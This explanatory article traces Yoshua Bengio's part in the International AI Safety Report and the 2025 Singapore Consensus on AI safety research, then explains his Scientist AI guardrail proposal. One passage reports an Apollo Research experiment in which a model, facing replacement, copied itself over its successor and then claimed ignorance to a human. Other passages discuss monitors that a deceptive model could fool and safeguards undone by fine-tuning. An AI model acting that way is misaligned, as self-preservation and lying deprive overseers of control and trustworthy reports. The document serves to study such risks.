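# Yoshua Bengio's role in the Singapore Conference on AI and the Singapore Consensus

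## Before Singapore: Bengio and the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to early 2025

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do so. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff discussed it at a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and a second gathering revised it in May 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sat on the eight-member committee that planned the first meeting and drafted the text. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which the Singapore Consensus builds on.

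Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He became known for his work on deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which underlies nearly all of today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work.

Bengio turned publicly to AI risk in 2023. In March he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reprints the letter with his name first among the signatures. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, quotes his warning that humans could lose control to rogue AI systems in "as little as a few years". His views on AI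 risk were therefore already well known when the British government picked him that autumn to chair a neutral report on the subject, which is partly why the Report's rules matter.

### How the Report works

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries there agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, and the UK as host commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set the scope. Bengio and his team were to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. They were also to "identify areas of research priority", which the Singapore Consensus later did at length.

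Within those limits, the chair has a great deal of power. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Governments act through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one member. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being written and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get its members to agree, and Bengio decides if they can't. A member who still objects cannot block a sentence but can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

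The Report departs from the model usually cited for it, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a UK government press release of January 2025, describes the Report as "inspired by" the IPCC. But government delegates to the IPCC approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for their governments to disown the result. The Report avoids that negotiation but gets a weaker endorsement. Its ban on recommendations probably makes governments more willing to take part, since they risk little by nominating an adviser to a report that can't recommend policy.

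In his foreword to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that the UK's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" had mattered to him. The UK still supplied most of the secretariat through its AI Safety Institute, and two more people came from Mila. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the views of Bengio, as chair, or of any government that supported it.

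### The January 2025 edition

An interim version, by 75 experts, came out in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. It has 96 contributors, which some official accounts round up to 100, and runs to 229 pages before the references. Governments and international bodies nominated only the panel, and Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) incorrectly says that governments and international bodies nominated all 96 contributors.

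The International AI Safety Report covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to address them. It described rapid progress in capabilities and no agreement about what would come next: further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Developers of the leading models had been using about four times more computing power for training each year. The report divided risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable answers, bias, loss of control) and systemic effects such as job losses or the dependence of whole sectors on a few companies. It classed scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms. According to the report, evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing, but experts interpreted it very differently.

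Loss of control is the risk most closely associated with Bengio, but the International AI Safety Report discusses it in more measured terms than his public warnings do. It reports broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. Experts disagreed about the next several years, with some considering it implausible, some likely, and some a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The passage shows no sign that Bengio used his control over the wording to promote his own estimate.

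The report found that techniques for addressing the risks existed but all had limits. Interpretability, the attempt to explain why a model produced a given output, remained "severely limited". The edition's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early on thin evidence may impose useless measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur first.

Bengio added his own note because the field had advanced between 5 December 2024, when writing ended, and publication. OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to read the risk assessments with that in mind.

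The most useful part of the report for Singapore was a short list near the front. The writers said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", but they found broad consensus among researchers that progress on these questions would help: how fast capabilities will advance and how to measure that reliably; what thresholds of risk should trigger action; how policymakers can get the information they need about public safety; how developers and governments can assess risk; how the models work inside; and how engineers can design them to behave reliably. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on this list, and most of it outlines a research agenda.

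### Were there 33 governments?

The introduction to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) incorrectly describes the Report as "backed by 33 governments". The panel list in the *International AI Safety Report* has 30 countries and three international bodies: the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) correctly refers to "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations", a phrase the *Singapore Consensus* presumably shortened.

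The UK government's note to the Bletchley mandate, under which "governments" includes international organisations acting within their powers, does little to support the wording. It was a convention for the summit's own list, which included 29 states and the EU but not the UN or the OECD. The panel's membership has also changed. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 still had 33 places, with Australia's and the Philippines' empty. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations plus the EU, the UN and the OECD.

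"Backed" is the less precise of the two words. Each government and body on the list named an adviser, but none signed the findings.

### Earlier attempts to show agreement

The Report was the most elaborate of several efforts Bengio joined that were meant to show that scientists agree about AI risk. The first and simplest was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Hinton first among the scientists, names the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as fellow signatories, and notes that no leader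 from Meta had signed.

The signers asked for no law, budget or institution. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge how many experts took the worst risks seriously. It did show how many were concerned, but it could hardly serve as guidance, since the people building the systems and the people most alarmed by them could both sign it.

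*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared online before the Bletchley summit, and the journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included a third Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

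They asked governments for much more than money:

- Regulators should require developers to give outside auditors deep access to frontier models from the start of development.
- Developers should carry the burden of proof, through "safety cases": structured arguments, with evidence, that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits.
- Requirements should tighten automatically when AI reaches set capabilities, and relax if progress slows.
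- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it.

In May 2024, Bengio published both an interim Report that could not make recommendations and a paper that recommended licensing. He seems to have been careful to keep the two roles separate. Bengio and his colleagues called theirs a "short consensus paper", which is fair, but agreement among 25 people who chose to write a paper together is weak evidence of what the field thinks. The paper is more useful as evidence of who would later work together, since six of the eight members of the Singapore committee co-wrote it: Bengio, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. The other two members are Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and Max Tegmark of MIT.

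The Venice meeting of September 2024 was the closest precedent for the Singapore conference. It was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang had started in October 2023 to bring Western and Chinese scientists together. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants had proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously. In Venice they turned to enforcement, according to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

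The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to agree on emergency preparations, including model registration and incident reporting. The signers also wanted states to require a high-confidence safety case, with independent audits, before developers deploy models above certain capability thresholds. They called on governments and philanthropists to fund independent research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what a developer or another state claims about its AI. They wanted states to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from their competition over capabilities.

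It is not entirely clear how much money they had in mind. In that copy of the statement, the research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has "a third", the same share as in the *Science* paper. Gardels's article appeared in the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

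Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Song and Xue all signed, as did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. So did two people from Singapore: Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the country's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which would organise the 2025 meeting. Two weeks after Venice, Mila reported, Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, which had 21 signers and set out ten principles for developing and governing AI.

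By the end of 2024, Bengio had helped produce one statement that company chiefs signed but that called for nothing specific, and others that called for much more but had the support of few or no leaders of the big Western AI companies. Research priorities were a plausible middle course because they give funders and laboratories something to do without committing anyone to a regulation.

### The opening for Singapore

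Singapore's government had already tried a broader version of the exercise at the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023, a month after Bletchley. The Ministry of Communications and Information reported in *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) that 42 delegates had drawn up twelve "SCAI Questions". Delegates asked how to make AI reliable, evaluate its safety, and reduce catastrophic risks and present harms, but also how to improve education, share data and solve scientific problems. In the question on catastrophic risk, they acknowledged that opinions differ on how severe and how probable such risks are.

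Bengio seems not to have attended the 2023 conference, since the Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts* does not list him. He influenced the 2025 meeting through the Report. The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* names it and the twelve questions from 2023 as the starting points for the discussions. IMDA had inside knowledge of the Report because Denise Wong, Singapore's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel, worked at IMDA.

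Bengio's team had timed the January edition for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The summit ended in a public split when the US and the UK declined to sign its declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "safe" AI. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, a Euronews article by Davies, says the two countries objected to the declaration's lack of substance and were not against safety. That explanation fits the UK better than the US, whose vice president, J. D. Vance, had used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

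Tegmark told Davies after the Singapore meeting that Paris had left people with the mistaken impression that there was no agreement about AI safety, and he credited Singapore's government with showing otherwise. He had helped write the Consensus, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it. Singapore scheduled its meeting for April, in the year-long gap between the Paris summit and the next one, in India.

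## Planning the conference and drafting the text, April to June 2025

IMDA organised the 2025 edition of SCAI with support from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), and called it the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (the Exchange). The date was awkward for politicians. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), the digital minister pointed out that Singapore would vote in a general election seven days later. But the city was also hosting some 8,500 people for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, which made it much easier to fill a room with AI researchers for a day. This probably also tilted the attendance towards people who publish machine-learning papers.

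The Expert Planning Committee shaped the programme and prepared a consultation draft of the Consensus. Teo thanked its members by name for their work on the programme. All eight members are academics, so company staff contributed to the text mainly by commenting on it. According to the Consensus, every participant received the draft, and several rounds of written and in-person comments followed.

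The draft mattered a great deal because Singapore published the finished document on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, which left little time to replace it. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025), last updated two days before the meeting, already divides the day into the three parts of the published text: developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them once they are in use. Participants could ask the drafters to add, cut or reword items, but anyone who wanted a different structure would have had to win the argument and get the document rewritten in those twelve days. If Bengio shaped the text directly, he most likely did so at this early stage, though the Consensus does not record which of the eight designed what.

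### The day's programme

The opening session ran from 9 to 10 a.m., with a welcome from Singapore followed by Bengio's keynote. The session on developing safe systems took up the rest of the morning. The afternoon began with an hour of small-group discussions, followed by sessions on risk assessment and then on monitoring and intervention, and ended with an hour for takeaways. Excluding the opening and closing sessions, the schedule allowed five hours of discussion, or less than three minutes per person if more than 100 people had spoken in turn.

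So the participants were there to respond to a text, and could hardly have written one. The best evidence of how they responded comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which sent a fellow, Dong Ting. Its article *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Dong was a panellist in the session on risk assessment and joined the discussion of the conference report.

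Teo described the task more ambitiously, as co-creating "a roadmap for global AI safety research". She wanted to move from the questions produced at the 2023 conference to action. She also wanted participants to discuss how to turn safety research into policy, and complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers because too few pathways connect them with researchers. The Consensus itself was limited to technical research.

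### What Bengio may have said

The programme lists the keynote as "International AI Safety Report & Upcoming Research Directions". CISS confirms that Bengio gave a keynote but does not describe its content. The closest substitute for an account of the keynote is a talk he gave three days earlier to open the Singapore Alignment Workshop, a separate event in the city. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, ran the workshop for more than 150 researchers.

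Bengio began the workshop talk, published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), with his personal reasons for changing his mind in 2023. He had started to think that his children and grandchild "might not have a life in 10, 20 years". He then summarised the Report and discussed newer evidence about AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals.

One piece of that evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and it had found that the length of task the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months. Bengio extrapolated this trend and estimated that AI would reach human level in about five years, but he warned that nobody can be sure of the future and that the tasks were of one particular kind.

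He also described an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A model found in its files that a new version was going to replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version and ran the command to do so. When a human asked what had happened, it said it did not know. Bengio reasoned that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is replaced or retrained. He stressed that these were controlled experiments and that no AI had escaped. But he argued that the precautionary principle should apply when a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is.

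As a remedy, he proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals. It could check the actions an untrusted agent proposes, because predicting that an action will hurt people requires knowledge but not goals. If developers used another agent as the monitor, it might be deceptive too. For the same reason, he called it "crazy dangerous" to let AI agents do the research for the next generation of AI.

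Bengio may have given much the same talk on the Saturday, since the talk's two halves fit the keynote's title quite well. But "Upcoming research directions" could equally mean the field's priorities, and Bengio, as the Report's chair, was a natural speaker for a government meeting built partly on it. Some of the later contributors to the Consensus had probably heard the workshop version. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), FAR.AI's summary, lists talks by Stephen Casper of MIT, Tegan Maharaj, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI and Mark Brakel, all of whom co-wrote the Consensus.

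### Who attended

The usual attendance figure is over 100 people from 11 countries, which IMDA officials give in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site. CISS reports almost 100 people from more than a dozen countries and says the conference lasted two days instead of one. The organisers' programme covers a single day, so CISS is probably wrong about the length. The difference in headcount is too small to matter. Davies includes the EU among the 11 countries, so the number of countries depends partly on what counts as a country.

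OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had people at the conference, according to Davies. Meta's presence is the most interesting, because none of its leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Singapore Conference on AI (2025) lists a second person from Mila, Benjamin Prud'homme, its vice-president for policy, safety and global affairs, and at least five researchers from Singapore's universities and science agency.

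Many governments had by then set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* (2025) reports that all of them took part, including the American and Chinese institutes. That would be a real achievement only two months after the US had refused to sign the Paris declaration. But the Consensus lists no contributors from the US institute. It seems most likely that someone from the institute attended the meeting without putting their name to the document.

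### Release, 8 May to 25 June

*Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), a notice of the release by the regulatory news service MLex, credits the document to an expert committee with input from over 100 contributors. This is a fair description of how the document was produced, and it claims less than the IMDA officials' phrase, the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts".

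Davies quotes two members of the committee, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University and Tegmark. Xue called the synthesis "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". Tegmark said competing companies can cooperate because they can share their worries about safety without sharing their "secret sauce". He thought rival governments also had a reason to cooperate, since none of them wants a nuclear explosion in another country. (A highlighted quotation on the Euronews page credits the nuclear remark to Xue, but the article attributes it to Tegmark.) Tegmark went further than the Consensus in hoping that governments would soon treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs must pass trials before going on sale.

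Davies does not mention Bengio, MLex names him without quoting him, and no comment from him on the release has turned up in the press. This is a little surprising, since he is the most famous member of the committee. He may have been content to let the hosts and Tegmark speak to the press.

The document then went to governments, as Teo had said it would. IMDA (2025) reported that it was on the agenda of a ministerial roundtable at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit in late May. According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, technical experts outlined the three research areas, and the governments acknowledged the Consensus as important for future discussions. This acknowledgement did not commit any government to fund anything. On 25 June the Consensus appeared on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers.

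### "Bengio et al."

Bengio is listed first on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) because his name comes first alphabetically among the eight committee members. The author list has three groups, each in alphabetical order: the committee members, from Bengio to Zhang; then Casper, Lee, Mindermann and Wilfred; and then everyone else, starting with Vidhisha Balachandran and Fazl Barez. Researchers will naturally cite the arXiv version as "Bengio et al.", which in most of computer science would suggest that Bengio led the work.

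The Consensus names five writing coordinators: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Casper, and Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee of IMDA. Only Tegmark was also on the planning committee. *Wired* credited him with helping to convene the meeting, though Davies calls him just a contributor. On this evidence, Tegmark has a better claim than Bengio to be the main individual behind the 2025 text. IMDA may have a better claim than either, since it organised the event and supplied two of the coordinators.

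Bengio may have had more influence indirectly. Mindermann and Casper had both worked on the Report, whose writers Bengio appoints. They knew its categories and evidence well and probably drew on them when they wrote up the Consensus, though this is an inference from their work on both documents. Nothing in the Consensus shows Bengio directing either of them, and two specialists in AI safety could have reached similar wording without him.

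The publicity gave Bengio more prominence than the list of writing coordinators did. Teo named him first and Tegmark second when she thanked the committee, and her order was not alphabetical. MLex also puts those two names first. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the official page for the document, mentions only one scientist, Bengio, as chair of the Report. Singapore clearly valued the association. It probably helped to bring people to the meeting and get ministers to look at the result, which is a different kind of influence from writing the text.

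### Can invited participants speak for a field?

According to the official page, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research matter. An obvious objection is that agreement at the conference mainly reflects whom the organisers invited. Organisers who want to demonstrate agreement have a reason to invite people likely to agree, and a researcher who thinks AI safety is a distraction has little reason to attend a Saturday conference on it. Six of the eight committee members had already co-written the *Science* paper in favour of much more spending on safety.

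The Consensus reports that everyone received the draft and could object to it, in writing or in person, and that the drafters revised it more than once. This makes it less likely that the committee attributed its own opinions to other contributors. The Consensus also notes that its contributors speak as individuals, so it does not claim that their employers or governments endorse it.

A fair process among the people invited cannot show what others think, but the people who came were a fairly mixed group. Some worked for competing companies or for universities in rival countries, and the authors include Rumman Chowdhury, known mostly for work on the harms AI already does, such as bias. Because their interests and worries differed so much, their agreement on a list of research topics is some evidence of what others think. It would be stronger evidence if the list had been harder to agree on.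 Contributors give up almost nothing when someone else adds a topic, whereas ranking the topics or dividing a budget among them would have forced people to choose.

The note about individuals also means that an OpenAI researcher who signs does not commit OpenAI, and an official who signs does not commit their government. The document therefore cannot support Tegmark's claim, reported by Davies, that governments and technology firms have reached a consensus on AI safety because it is in everyone's interest. The note applies to Bengio as well. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yoshua BENGIO* (2025), his entry on the participant list, gives his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila but does not mention that he chairs the Report.

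Singapore also responded by leaving the text open to revision. The official page describes it as a "living document" and still invites views from researchers, and the IMDA officials promised to revise it as comments came in from governments, industry and civil society. This gives people who were not invited a way to object, but it will do little about the selection problem if only people who already think the exercise worthwhile write in.

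## What the 2025 text took from the Report and from Bengio's research

*The Singapore Consensus*, which Singapore opened to comment in May 2025, sorts technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition added a fourth area.

Risk assessment means estimating how severe and how likely a harm would be. One open problem is how outsiders can test a company's model when neither side fully trusts the other. Ideally the test would be double-blind. The evaluators would have no direct access to the model's parameters, which are the company's most valuable secret, and the company would never learn which tests they ran, so it couldn't prepare the model for them. Researchers know such arrangements are possible but still have to settle how much access each kind of test requires.

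Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Open-weight models are a hard case because anyone can download and retrain their parameters. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undo their safeguards. The Singapore Consensus suggests changing how developers train such models from the start, or teaching them harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

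Control means monitoring deployed AI systems and intervening when something goes wrong. It also includes tracking AI across the economy and preparing society for disruption. Even an off-switch takes some research, because shutting down an AI that is driving a car is safe only if something else can take over the driving.

The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is a form of control if "the system" means the language model alone, but it belongs to development if the filter is part of the system. (The caption that explains this in the Consensus gets its own numbering wrong, and files the filter under development and risk assessment instead.)

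### What came from the Report

The Singapore Consensus credits the Report as the inspiration for its "defence-in-depth model". In engineering, the term means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. The three areas of risk assessment, development and control fit this model only loosely. Development and control are layers, since a monitor can catch problems that training missed, but risk assessment does not prevent harm by itself. The Consensus applies the idea most directly when it suggests that researchers combine several control methods and estimate the chance that they succeed jointly. This estimate would be difficult to make because layers can fail together. For example, a model that fools one AI monitor may well fool another that learned from similar data.

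The Singapore Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the Report, which it cites, and spells out that the definition includes agents.

Each area also opens by citing a chapter of the Report: 3.3 for risk assessment, 3.4.1 for development and 3.4.2 for control. All three are in the third part of the Report, on techniques for dealing with risk. The drafters use the earlier parts, on capabilities and risks, to explain why research is needed. For example, they quote the Report's passage on how widely experts disagree about loss of control, and conclude that the field needs better methods for assessing that risk.

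The main difference in purpose is that the Report describes what researchers know, while the Consensus describes what they should study next. For example, the Report found interpretability severely limited, and the Consensus calls for developing methods that work on large models and find flaws better than external testing does.

The Report was also one source among many. The drafters name thirteen other research agendas:

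- Government bodies produced two: the UK AI Security Institute's priorities for a research fund, and guidelines on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Companies produced three: Anthropic's recommended research directions, Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of human-level AI, and OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety.
- The other eight are the 2024 *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues; papers led by Usman Anwar on language models, Dan Hendrycks on unsolved safety problems, Jiaming Ji on alignment, Bo Li on trustworthy AI, Anka Reuel on technical governance and Laura Weidinger on social harms; and MIT's AI Risk Repository.

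Only the *Science* paper has Bengio as its first author, but the Report is the only one of the fourteen that the drafters tie to all three areas.

### Where the text cites Bengio

Besides the Report, the reference list includes three research papers that Bengio co-wrote, and the drafters rely on some much more than others.

The Singapore Consensus cites the *Science* paper only as one of the agendas, not in support of any particular claim. It omits the paper's calls for licensing and for spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. It does discuss safety cases, which the paper recommended that developers produce, but cites other researchers for them.

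The second paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), sets out the plan for Scientist AI. The drafters cite it when discussing how to control very powerful systems. They state as fact that AI agents, especially future ones that broadly outperform humans, pose major additional risks, and cite both this paper and the Report in support. This is the closest the Consensus comes to endorsing one of Bengio's positions.

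The Consensus is more reserved about Bengio's remedy, Scientist AI, which it says "could be used" to check what an agent proposes to do. It presents Scientist AI as an option in a short list that also includes "AI control", a method for monitoring a model on the assumption that the model may be trying to evade the monitor. That list is one of five lines of research on the same problem.

The drafters overstate the paper's findings in one respect. They cite it for the claim that certain approaches "could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified", with known margins of error. The paper contains no equations, and it calls for more research on whether such a guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. Bengio was not the only person who could have introduced the idea, since Sören Mindermann, one of the writing coordinators, had co-written the paper.

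The third paper is *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple with Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others. It concerns systems designed to meet their specification, either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. The drafters describe this as the aim of several research programmes, but say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. They therefore present this approach as an option too, although three members of the planning committee had co-written the paper.

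The Consensus recommends research on "minimally-agentic systems" as one way to keep AI from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. The idea is very close to Bengio's, but the text does not name him there. The diagram behind it comes from an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio was one of several people making that argument in early 2025, so its presence in the Consensus is weak evidence of his influence.

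### How Scientist AI would work

Developers train today's leading models partly to imitate human text and partly to earn rewards. Bengio and colleagues argue that either method can produce an AI with goals nobody intended. They propose training Scientist AI, a system with two components, to explain data instead.

The first is a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Under Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to how well the theory predicts the data multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand. Simpler theories start out more probable, because each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely.

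The world model treats most text as evidence about its author. A web page that claims X shows that someone wrote X, which may be because X is true or because of the writer's motives. Separating these causes is meant to let people ask the system whether X is true and get an answer rather than a prediction of what a person would say.

The second component, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities. It averages the answers of all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. There are too many theories to go through one by one, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

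To turn this into a guardrail, developers would have the system estimate the chance that each action an agent proposes would break the safety rules, considering the plausible readings of those rules. If the estimate is above a set limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose an agent that looks after a hospital's computers proposes to delete a folder to save space. The world model has three theories about the folder (the numbers are invented):

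| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a leftover copy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It is a backup that staff sometimes need | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.0080 |
| It holds current patient records | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The contributions add up to 0.0269, or about 2.7 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1 percent and allowed the deletion.

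Two thirds of the estimated risk comes from a theory that is probably false. The method is attractive because it takes such theories into account, but its weakness is that it can only do so if the world model generates them. Without the third theory, the estimate would have been about 0.9 percent and the folder would have been deleted. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for generating theories had so far handled only short ones in specialised fields.

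### Could it become an agent anyway?

The main objection is that a machine that only answers questions can still act on the world through the people who read its answers. If it had any goals, it could choose answers that served them. For example, a forecast of an election result might help bring that result about. More crudely, a user could keep asking what an agent would do next and carry out each answer.

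Bengio and colleagues give several responses to the concern that the system could have hidden goals. The system trains on a fixed set of data and gets no reward for anything that happens in the world. It keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan. Each properly posed question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not substitute an answer that served a hidden goal. A theory that contains a hidden agenda also takes more bits to state, so it starts out less probable.

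To guard against users who build an agent on purpose, a second Scientist AI could screen the questions and answers. But according to the paper, technical measures would not be enough here, and laws and treaties would also be needed.

The neatest reply, the one about unique answers, assumes a perfectly trained network, which nobody can build. An imperfect network could make errors that happen to form a pattern. Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so Scientist AI would have to keep up with the best agents of companies with much larger budgets.

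### LawZero's 2026 result

Bengio launched an organisation, LawZero, to build the system. It started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues addressed imperfect training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. By the theorem, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step of training. If no band starts with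 more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the harder part is arguing that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that are hard to bring about by accident. To cause one, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and random errors are rarely coordinated. For C, they forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. Training could still favour dangerous predictors, but only by coincidence.

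The case for a small R seems fairly convincing for elaborate harms, such as a long deception. The case for a small C is weaker, since it depends on how real training behaves, and the theorem assumes a limit on C. According to the paper, a network might also hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, which would be hard to audit.

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or mistakes due to lack of data. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. By July 2026, LawZero had a much more precise safety argument than the one the Consensus cited, but still no complete method for building the system.

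The guardrail had also changed. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't, and sets no absolute limit. Suppose leaving the hospital folder alone carried a 2.6 percent risk of harm, because a full disk might crash the computers. A comparative rule would probably allow the system to delete the folder if deletion carried a 2.7 percent risk. But the paper's analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, so a case like this, where doing nothing is also risky, would need separate treatment.

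### Research that rivals can share

The Consensus spends only a few lines on Scientist AI and gives more prominence to "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competing companies or countries gain from sharing. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. It argues that serious AI incidents would hurt everyone, and that some safety advances give their developers little competitive advantage.

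Developers could, for example, share the risk thresholds at which they would act, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management practices fail. A company or country that finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide might want to warn the others. The Singapore Consensus adds that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, as opposed to just testing for them, could be too sensitive to share.

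The comparison with aircraft makers is helpful, but it makes the AI industry look better than it is. Aviation also has regulators who certify aircraft and official investigators who examine crashes, so safety does not depend on manufacturers' goodwill alone. AI companies may find safety harder to separate from competition, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. The argument works best for incident reports and warnings, which reveal little about how to build a better model.

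### Priorities without a ranking

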